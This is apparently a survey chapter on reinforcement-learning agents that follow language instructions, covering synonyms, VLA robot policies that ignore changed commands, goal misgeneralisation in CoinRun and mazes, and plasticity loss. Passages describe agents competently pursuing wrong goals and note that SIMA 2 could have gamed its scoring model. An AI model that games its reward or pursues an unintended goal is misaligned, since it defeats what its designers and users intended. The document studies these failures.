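An agent that learns its vocabulary from rewards has no way to infer that a "bunk" is a bed. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) therefore gave an agent BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text that already encoded many such relations. They froze BERT's weights so that training on a few fixed sentences would not degrade it, and trained the rest of the agent on commands such as "Put a train on the bed". They then tested the agent on commands with words replaced by synonyms, or on instructions that people had typed freely.

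There were three objects to move and two places to put them, so random placement would succeed 17% of the time.

| Language encoder | Training wording | New word for object | New word for destination | Both | Typed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 99% | 48% | 9% | 3% | 36% |
| Word pieces, no pretraining, typing errors in training | 97% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
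| BERT, averaged over words | 99% | 94% | 74% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with extra attention | 99% | 93% | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT with extra attention, typing errors in training | 98% | 88% | 79% | 70% | 70% |

BERT helped a lot with synonyms. On instructions typed by people, however, two of the BERT agents did worse than an agent with no pretraining that had been trained on misspelled commands. People wrote instructions like "Place a toyvehicle on the bed", so the agent had to handle both unfamiliar words and typing errors. The best agent used BERT and was also trained on commands in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key.

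That agent scored 70%, about the same as the 69% people scored when they followed the instructions themselves, though only five people took part. Some instructions were ambiguous or named the wrong object, so 100% may have been impossible. The agent had already practised with every object and movement in the test, and only the wording was new.

### A harder benchmark in Craftax

In *CrafText Benchmark* (2025), Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues combined varied wording with a world that changes while the agent acts. The benchmark uses Craftax, the survival game from Matthews and colleagues' experiments, and has 3,924 instructions. Some require a single achievement, while others require the agent to build a shape, place something relative to a landmark, or do things in a certain order. GPT-4 wrote the sentences, and a program checks whether the agent has carried them out.

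One test rewords familiar instructions, and another combines familiar objects and tasks in new ways. For example, an agent that has placed stone beside a lake and made a square of plants might have to make a square of stone. The table shows results on the medium-difficulty tasks.

| Method | Training instructions | Reworded | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent with a pretrained text encoder | 40% | 36% | 22% |
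| The same, with a plan from GPT-4 | 45% | 35% | 28% |
| Text adjusts how the network processes images (FiLM) | 43% | 35% | 26% |
| Agent that predicts future text and images (Dynalang) | 15% | 5% | 10% |

Even the best agent failed more than half the time on instructions it had trained on, so language was only part of the difficulty. On instructions with conditions or a required order, no method exceeded a 17% success rate in training. The agents did best on simple achievements, where FiLM reached 76%. Every agent also earned a small reward for ordinary progress in the game, so an agent may collect wood even if it ignores the instruction "collect wood". These scores may therefore overstate how well the agents understood the instructions.

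New combinations reduced success more than rewording did, but their goals may also have been harder to carry out. The GPT-4 plans helped most with new combinations, probably because they broke an unfamiliar instruction into familiar steps. They helped less with rewording, where a reworded instruction could lead to a plan unlike those the agent had practised.

In *Instruction Following with Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Virtual Environments*, Volovikova, Skrynnik and colleagues completely separated interpreting the instruction from acting on it. A language model converts the instruction into a list of subtasks, and a program passes them one at a time to a policy trained without the original sentences. In their building game, a subtask is the colour and position of one block. Like GenZ-LTL's policy, the policy can practise a small set of subgoals thoroughly, but it can't correct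 a mistake in the list because it never sees the user's instruction.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that uses one pretrained model for both language and movement. The model is a version of the company's Gemini that watches a game on screen and controls it with a keyboard and mouse. The agent first learned from recordings of people playing, paired with instructions. Gemini had added reasoning and dialogue to some of these recordings. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that were checked automatically. Its ten training environments included seven commercial games.

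The SIMA Team measured success rates in two games that it had kept out of training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game with unfamiliar menus and rules. The other was Minecraft, where the team used 50 kinds of task that involved fighting, gathering or crafting. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds of task, and SIMA 1 completed two. Each kind had 15 different starting worlds, and an agent did not have to succeed in all of them for that kind to count as completed, so 26 out of 50 does not mean a 52% success rate.

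People new to the games also found them difficult, succeeding on about 19% of their first attempts at a sample of the tasks in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. They ran out of time more often than the agent, which more often failed because it explored badly. SIMA 2 was not trained on Minecraft gameplay, but Gemini's pretraining data contained a lot about the game, so ASKA, which came out in 2024, is a better test of unfamiliar material. In a third held-out game, The Gunk, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with people giving it instructions, but the team did not measure its success rate there.

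### What text provides and what needs practice

Pretraining on text helps most when the wording is new but the behaviour is familiar. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all the gameplay instructions it was trained on were in English. When a user asked for "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it interpreted this as the red house. These are demonstrations without success rates, but they are consistent with the large gains from BERT when instructions used synonyms. In CrafText, rewording still lowered success by 4 to 10 percentage points for the three agents with pretrained text encoders, so the problem remains for smaller models.

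To handle a new object or setting, an agent must connect words with what it sees, which it can't learn from text alone. SIMA 1 had learned the word "campfire" in other games but struggled to find one in ASKA. SIMA 2 recognised the campfire, probably because Gemini's pretraining included images as well as text.

The evidence that text pretraining helps is weaker for new combinations of actions and objects. The 2019 agents and the kitchen agent did well without it, thanks to varied practice or a suitable network. The CrafText agents had pretrained encoders and still lost more than a third of their success rate on new combinations. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but even if an encoder captures the meaning of "slice the lettuce", the agent's policy may not be able to carry it out.

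Movement is the skill that most clearly needs practice. Without gameplay training, the smaller Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's training environments and a larger one on 7.0%, even after the SIMA Team had worked on the models' prompts. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Training on gameplay brought the smaller model close to human performance in the same environments.

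Further practice also helped in ASKA, where SIMA 2 at first struggled with a crafting menu unlike any in its training games. One Gemini model proposed tasks, another scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it first passed less than a quarter and eventually passed them all. The model that supplied the training scores also scored this test, so the agent could have learned to get high scores without getting better at the tasks, as with AGILE. But in a separate test where people gave the instructions, a version that had practised this way got much further in the game and built a shelter within an hour, which suggests that the practice did improve its play.

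## Policies that ignore or misread their command

A policy can succeed on every command in its training set without using any of them. Suppose a robot arm trains at two tables, one with a red mat and one with a blue mat. Each table has a cup on the left and a ball on the right. The instruction is always "pick up the cup" at the red table and "pick up the ball" at the blue table. One policy, π(a | s, g), looks for the object named in the instruction. Another, π(a | s), never receives the instruction and has learned to pick up the cup when it sees a red mat and the ball when it sees a blue one.

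Both policies succeed in every training episode, and they still succeed if a tester rewords the instructions, changes the lighting or moves the objects around. Their results differ only when the tester swaps the commands, asking for the ball at the red table and the cup at the blue one. The first policy still succeeds every time, while the second fails every time.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the instruction adds nothing to what the image already shows. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound:

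I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how strongly the action a depends on the instruction ℓ for a given image v. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given only the image. At the two tables, the right side is zero. If each table had both instructions equally often, the right side would be one bit, and the policy without instructions would fail half the time. If the red table had 99 demonstrations with the cup and one with the ball, it would be about 0.08 bits, and a policy could ignore the instruction and still succeed 99% of the time. The bound applies to the training data. A policy trained on such data may still learn to follow instructions, but doing so would barely improve its fit to the data.

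### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations that differ from training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a case where an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. The policy at the red table fits this description because it picks up the cup without fumbling when asked for the ball.

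An incompetent agent also earns little reward, but it doesn't do anything coherent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the contrast with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it followed a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it behaved incompetently and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward, even though its input included those losses. Its competence made the result worse, because an agent that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

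Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it succeed. Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal or under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that walked to the target's old position was pursuing a goal, compared with 7% for a policy that got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

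A wrongly specified reward causes a different problem, in which the agent scores well on a reward that does not match what the designer wanted. The robot arm that learned to seek out false detections is an example. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct and the agent scores badly on it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The agent receives no separate command, but the coin's position on the screen shows where it should go. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

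The agent still collected many coins because they were in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident.

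When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped more. Shah and colleagues found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere. But a small amount of variety is not always enough. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

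Sometimes the training rewards fit more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Going to the yellow object and going to the line would have earned the same rewards in training, so the agent's choice reflects the tendencies of its network and training algorithm.

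An agent can also misgeneralise when the training data do distinguish the two goals. In a game designed by Shah and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for collecting apples, and shields protect it from monsters. An agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, learned to value shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters, even though its training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, correctly switched to apples.

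Another test in CoinRun showed that a value function can be a poor guide to what a policy will do. The agent had an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that estimated values. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin had no clear effect on its estimates. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. An actor seeking the positions the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall, but this one walked through it in all 114 cases.

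### Robots that follow the scene

A *vision-language-action (VLA) policy* is built on a pretrained vision-language model and maps images and an instruction to robot movements. Demonstrations for these policies often repeat one task in one scene, as at the two tables. To test how much this matters, Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

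This shows that the benchmark hardly requires instructions, but the policy trained with them may still have used them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking policies trained with instructions and removing the instructions at test time. The table compares the two experiments on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The last two columns are for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies Fang and colleagues tested.

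| LIBERO suite | Trained with instructions | Trained without | OpenVLA-OFT with instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instructions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Object | 99% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Long | 92% | 86% | 95% | 85% |
| Goal | 97% | 10% | 98% | 10% |

In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that sees only the scene can pick the right task about one time in ten. In the other suites, the scene is usually enough to identify the task. Policies differ in how much they rely on the scene. Without instructions, the success rate averaged across all four suites was 69% for OpenVLA-OFT, 52% for π0.5 and 19% for its predecessor, π0.

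Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether policies obey a changed command. Its 50 tasks give new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. Some ask for an object that was only part of the background in training, and some involve objects that the policy never saw during fine-tuning on LIBERO. The table shows how often the gripper touched each object and how often the policy completed each task.

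| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched original task's object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The policies failed partly because some of the requested movements were new to them. But when Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from the scenes in one suite, average success on the same instructions doubled, from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore carry out many of these instructions, but had failed because the familiar object diverted them.

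Physical robots also fail to follow changed instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction in six real scenes to name another visible, reachable object. The policy π0.5 went for the original object in 81% of attempts and the requested one in 11%. For another policy, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94% and 4%.

### Amplifying the instruction

*Counterfactual Action Guidance* (CAG), which Fang and colleagues introduced with LIBERO-CF, makes an existing policy pay more attention to its instruction. At each decision it predicts one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

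a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy, and with ω = 0 the instruction has no effect. Suppose the arm at the red table would move 4 cm left, towards the cup, without an instruction, but only 1 cm left with the command "pick up the ball". The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, but the arm still moves left. With ω = 1.5 the movement becomes −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, or 0.5 cm to the right. With ω = 3 it is 5 cm to the right. Large values make movements less accurate, so Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on the scene.

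The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction left blank, or from a second policy trained only on images. With π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, the blank instruction raised the rate of touching the requested object from 31% to 41% and the success rate from 13% to 17%. The second policy raised them to 46% and 22%. Even with guidance, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 2% of the requested tasks. Guidance can strengthen a policy's response to the instruction, but it can't add a skill the policy lacks.

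LangForce instead changes the training by adding a term that rewards the network when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. This raised success on the 24 RoboCasa tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%. In a test with a physical arm and four vegetables in one scene, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts.

### Instructions that retrieve a remembered place

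A policy can respond to every change of instruction and still fail to look for the object. In training, the cup was always on the left and the ball always on the right, so a policy may learn to reach left for "cup" and right for "ball". *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *instruction shortcut*, in contrast to a *scene shortcut*, in which the arm goes wherever it went in that scene before. Swapping the commands exposes the scene shortcut, but a policy with an instruction shortcut passes that test at the two tables, so the tester also has to swap the objects' positions.

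| Test | Looks for the named object | Remembers a place for each scene | Remembers a place for each instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training command and layout | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Commands exchanged | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Objects exchanged | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to six VLA policies on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. π0.5 usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. To find out why, they kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to the place where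 the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes.

The result for π0.5 seems to conflict with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that the model went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of attempts on the same LIBERO suite. The studies used different pairs of scenes and requests. If the original target is where the requested object usually was in training, both shortcuts lead the arm to the same object, and counting which object it picked up can't show which shortcut the model used.

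A policy that relies on an instruction shortcut can still use vision. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, classified 381 attempts by π0.5 under altered scenes and commands. The arm followed a familiar behaviour from training in 69% of attempts, did what the new situation required or came close in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. In nine attempts, they swapped two objects and also shifted them by 10 cm. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but went for the wrong object, the one now near the requested object's old place.

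Zhang and colleagues looked inside π0.5 for the reason it often reaches for an object's remembered place after the object has moved. The instruction can affect the action by two routes. It goes directly to the part of the network that produces the action, and it also gets there through the parts that process the image. By a strict count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 therefore does locate the moved object and use its position, but the direct route often sends the arm to the remembered place instead. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to moved objects, so similar behaviour can have different causes.

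CAG can make matters worse because it amplifies the whole effect of the instruction, including the pull towards the remembered place. When Zhang and colleagues moved the alphabet soup, π0.5 reached it in 21 of 50 attempts without CAG and 5 with it. Most of the other attempts ended at the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Their own method strengthens the route through the image and removes the effect of the direct route. On moved objects in this suite, it raised success from 17% to 41%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 97% to 95%. The method did not help with the barbecue sauce, which π0.5 seemed unable to locate by name.

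### Demonstrations that rule out each shortcut

Both shortcuts can arise from the same data. When each scene has only one task and each instruction only one movement, a policy can choose the movement from either the scene or the instruction alone. Which one it relies on depends on its network and earlier training. Correcting each shortcut requires a different kind of extra data.

Ruling out the scene shortcut requires several instructions for the same scene. Fang and colleagues tested this on a physical arm, with 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene and up to two of each alternative task. The table gives the combined results for four alternative tasks, with ten attempts at each.

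| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

An agent can learn to choose its movements from the instruction alone unless training pairs the same instruction with several layouts that require different movements. Chen and colleagues trained a physical robot arm with 400 demonstrations. With objects in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts when all the demonstrations used one layout, and in 30 of 40 when they were divided evenly among four. Training on matched pairs of layouts in the same update raised this to 35.

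The camera must also show which movement the layout requires. In one simulated version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Varied demonstrations help only with the distinctions they cover. In one LIBERO suite, every instruction concerned a bowl, and the added demonstrations varied its destination. When the instruction named a new destination, the policy wrongly completed the old placement in 3 of 30 attempts, down from 29 without them. But the policy still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object.

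### Looking for the goal inside the network

Behavioural tests need a new scene or command for every suspected shortcut. Researchers can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read a policy's goal from its internal activity, but an accurate probe doesn't show that the policy follows its command. Jiang and colleagues used probes to identify the requested object from the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that process the instruction. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, yet on the same LIBERO suite π0.5 went for the requested object in only 13% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in only 1%. The instruction names the object, so a probe can succeed by recovering that word, whatever the policy does with it.

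An experiment in Craftax shows the same weakness with an agent that was given no instructions. The agent had about five million weights and had learned to earn the game's ordinary rewards. Probes accurately predicted its likely goals and subgoals from its internal activity. But probes that saw only its raw observations did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually show what it should do next. The experimenter then tried to change the agent's goal by editing its internal activity in the directions the probes had found, but the agent did not pursue the new goals. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent represented a goal, though it might represent one in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

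Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent on single rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original agent. The original agent then did as well on the new reward as the copy had. But each goal needed its own training and its own set of weights, so these seem more like separate reflexes than a single place in the network where someone could set any goal.

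Chen and colleagues took 45 attempts in which π0.5 had carried out the wrong familiar task and compared its internal state with the states that each of ten instructions produced in the same scene. The closest match was the task it actually carried out in 34 cases, while comparing only the instructions' wording picked that task in 22. In a separate test, they replaced the policy's internal state throughout an attempt with one from another task. The arm finished nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts and in none of the matched controls, though it never completed the other task. This is causal evidence that the internal state helps to select the target, but the replacement state also contained visual information from the other task, so the experiment did not isolate a representation of the goal.

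## Goals that change between stages of training

Designers often train one network in stages, each with its own goal. For example, the first stage might reward a maze agent for reaching a red cross, and the second for reaching a black ring. Changing the goal can have three effects, and each needs its own test.

| Effect | Test | Sign of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the old goal | After stage two, put a red cross alone in a maze | The agent no longer reaches it reliably |
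| Losing plasticity | Train a new network on the black ring only, and compare | The old network learns more slowly or ends up worse |
| Keeping the old goal as a preference | After stage two, put both objects in a maze | The agent often goes to the red cross |

An agent can show one effect without the others. It might still reach a lone red cross, learn about the ring as fast as a new network would, and prefer the cross when it sees both. That behavior suits a designer who wants one agent to handle both goals, but not a designer who meant to replace the first goal.

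### Forgetting and conflicting goals

In the corridor, a policy π(a | s) with no goal input can't retain two goals that lie in opposite directions. After training to reach cell 8, it goes right from cell 5, and after further training to reach cell 2, it goes left. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) call this *interference*, meaning that the tasks are incompatible and a single policy can't solve both. Forgetting includes any loss of an old task during training on a new one.

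They demonstrated this with images that each contained two handwritten digits. A network first learned to name the digit at the top left, then the one at the bottom right. It forgot the first task almost completely, even with established methods for preventing forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Giving the network a separate output layer, or *head*, for each task solved the problem.

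Storing old experience is a common remedy for forgetting, but it can't resolve interference. In the corridor, stepping right from cell 7 earns 1 in the first stage and 0 in the second. A network trained on equal amounts of both will predict a reward of 0.5, which is wrong in both stages. Kessler and colleagues therefore clear the stored experience when a new task begins and give each task its own output head. At test time their agent needs rewards rather than a command, because it learns which head to use by trying different ones.

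Stored experience helps agents keep earlier skills when tasks are compatible. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn, each with the parking space at a different angle. PPO, an algorithm that learns only from recent experience, lost its earlier skills after each switch. SAC, which reuses stored experience, kept them until new data began to replace the old samples.

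### Old goals that survive as preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier goals affect an agent's later choices. They trained agents in random mazes of 8 by 8 cells, each containing one goal object. The goals were crosses, plus signs, diamonds and rings in red, blue or black. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents, one for each possible goal, trained for a single stage of 3 million steps. Copies of these agents then trained for a second stage with a red or black goal, which produced 96 more agents.

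These agents received no command and learned their goals from rewards alone. Nothing in this training showed them how to choose between two objects. The researchers then tested that choice with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no goal had. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

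The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Most of an agent's choices therefore fit a consistent ranking, although this doesn't show that the network stores such a ranking.

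Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red objects, because the diamond shape had a weaker influence than the cross.

Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in matched agents never trained on them.

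When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably, though order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature.

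### Training as repeated projection

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young propose a model called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. An object's score is the sum of its colour and shape scores, and each stage of training adjusts those scores until the goal object's total reaches a target.

In a simplified case, all features learn equally fast, all scores start at 0 and the target is 1. Training on a red cross raises its score to 1, so red and cross each gain 0.5. The next goal, a black cross, already scores 0.5 because of its shape, so black and cross share the remaining 0.5 and gain 0.25 each.

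| Stage | Red | Black | Cross | Score of red cross | Score of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

The old goal, the red cross, now scores higher than the black cross, although the second stage rewarded only the black cross. The simplified model predicts that an agent that reaches one of the two will reach the red cross about 56% of the time, but this is not a measured result. With the stages reversed, the black cross would score 1.25 and the red cross 1. If the second goal were a black ring, which shares nothing with the red cross, black would gain the full 0.5 and both goals would score 1.

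In geometric terms, many combinations of feature scores give the black cross a total of 1, and together they form a flat surface. Training moves the current scores to the nearest point on that surface, which mathematicians call a projection. A second goal means a second projection, starting from where the first one ended. The full rule is

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

where w holds the ten numbers and φ marks the goal's features. The target score is 1/τ. The matrix S allows some features to learn faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the score of another. In the simplified case, S changes nothing and τ is 1. With the values that Brown and Young fitted, training on a black cross would add about 87% of the missing score to the cross shape and only 13% to black.

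They fitted the model's 57 adjustable settings to 298 agents, including many that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The table gives the average error of the predicted choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence, where 0 means a perfect prediction.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
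| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, so early goals clearly matter. The evidence for the model's account of order is weaker, because the version that ignores order fits almost as well. One reason may be that order matters mainly when two goals share exactly one feature, which was true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a second object. The difference between the two versions is larger in the harder test in the last column. No model that adds up separate feature scores could have an error below 0.125 on the full set, and this model's error is close to that limit.

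The experiments used one learning algorithm, one network design and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages and a single training run per agent. The influence of shape is probably due to this type of image-processing network. The assumption that feature scores add up would also fail for a goal whose parts matter only in combination.

Brown and Young connect the weak learning about new features with plasticity loss, but their model can produce it without any loss of learning ability. The agent learns little about black in the second stage because the cross shape already leads it to the goal. Psychologists call a similar effect *blocking*. For example, an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

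The second-stage mazes also gave the agent no reason to give up its old goal, the red cross, because they didn't contain it. The model's equations predict that if the designer instead leaves the red cross in the maze without a reward, each update will lower the score of red as well as raise the score of black.

### When networks stop learning

The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) defines plasticity loss as the gap in final error between an experienced network and a new one after both train on the latest task. If the experienced network finishes with an error of 0.3 and the new one with 0.1, the plasticity loss is 0.2. Performance on earlier tasks doesn't count, so a network can forget them completely without losing any plasticity.

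*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, on a repeating sequence of Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit. Rainbow learned more slowly on later visits to a game and usually ended with a worse policy, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because an agent that only forgot each game would relearn it equally well every time. The results are averages over only five runs because each experiment took up to 50 days.

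The network's weights changed less with each visit to the game Alien, even though the prediction error stayed large, and fewer units were active. Rainbow uses *ReLU* units, which output zero for any negative input, and a unit that outputs zero passes no learning signal to its incoming weights. Abbas and colleagues replaced each output with a pair, applying ReLU to both the input and its negative. An input of −2 then gives (0, 2) instead of 0, so part of the unit can still learn. This helped the agent keep learning across games.

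Switching between Atari games changes the images, dynamics and rewards together, so it can't isolate the effect of a new goal. The same researchers also cycled through different modes of single games, which mainly changed the dynamics. Rainbow again deteriorated in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster each time a mode returned and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders it kept performing well in all but one mode.

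Besides inactive units, Klein and colleagues list several possible causes, such as growing weights, less varied internal representations, and large prediction targets that produce unstable updates. These often occur together, so it is hard to tell causes from symptoms. *AltNet* (2025) also describes them as correlates and the precise cause as unknown.

### Changing targets and changing inputs

Researchers disagree about whether changing targets or changing inputs does more damage. When the corridor agent's goal moves from cell 8 to cell 2, the correct value of cell 7 falls from 0.9 to 0.59, so the network has to learn a new target for the same input. The agent also starts spending more time in the left-hand cells, so the network's inputs change too.

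Klein and colleagues survey the evidence on whether changing targets or changing inputs matter more. One group found inactive units even in offline learning, where the recorded inputs stay fixed, which suggests that changing targets matter more. Another group argues that new targets mainly cause forgetting, because the network can in principle fit them by adjusting its last layer, while new inputs may require it to rebuild its internal representations. Klein and colleagues reach no firm conclusion, partly because researchers have no good way to measure how much a learning problem has changed.

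How quickly tasks change also affects plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks can keep their plasticity when tasks change gradually, and that blending old and new tasks reduced the loss of plasticity after abrupt changes. Tests that switch tasks suddenly may therefore exaggerate plasticity loss for agents whose goals drift slowly, although a user can also change a goal abruptly.

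### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

The simplest remedy is to reset part of the network, usually the last layers, to random weights. A softer version mixes the old weights with random ones, for instance 80% old and 20% random. A full reset works best when the agent has stored experience to relearn from. Other methods keep the network's weights or internal signals within a healthy range. Klein and colleagues found that general methods like these often work better than those designed specifically to preserve plasticity.

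*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how large each update is relative to the weights. If the weights double in size and the updates stay the same size, each update makes half the relative change to the network. The proposed method keeps the weights at a fixed size and raises the learning rate again from time to time, so that the network can overwrite what it learned early on. On Atari games, agents recovered faster after these increases than after resets, but the final benefit varied between games. More frequent training updates led to larger gains, though training became unstable on some games. Stopping the learning-rate cycles after 40 million frames made the improvement more consistent.

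Remedies for plasticity loss don't always combine well. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) tests agents that control simulated bodies, with noise added to their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder of the three tasks. But resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest settings, the main problem was unstable value learning rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

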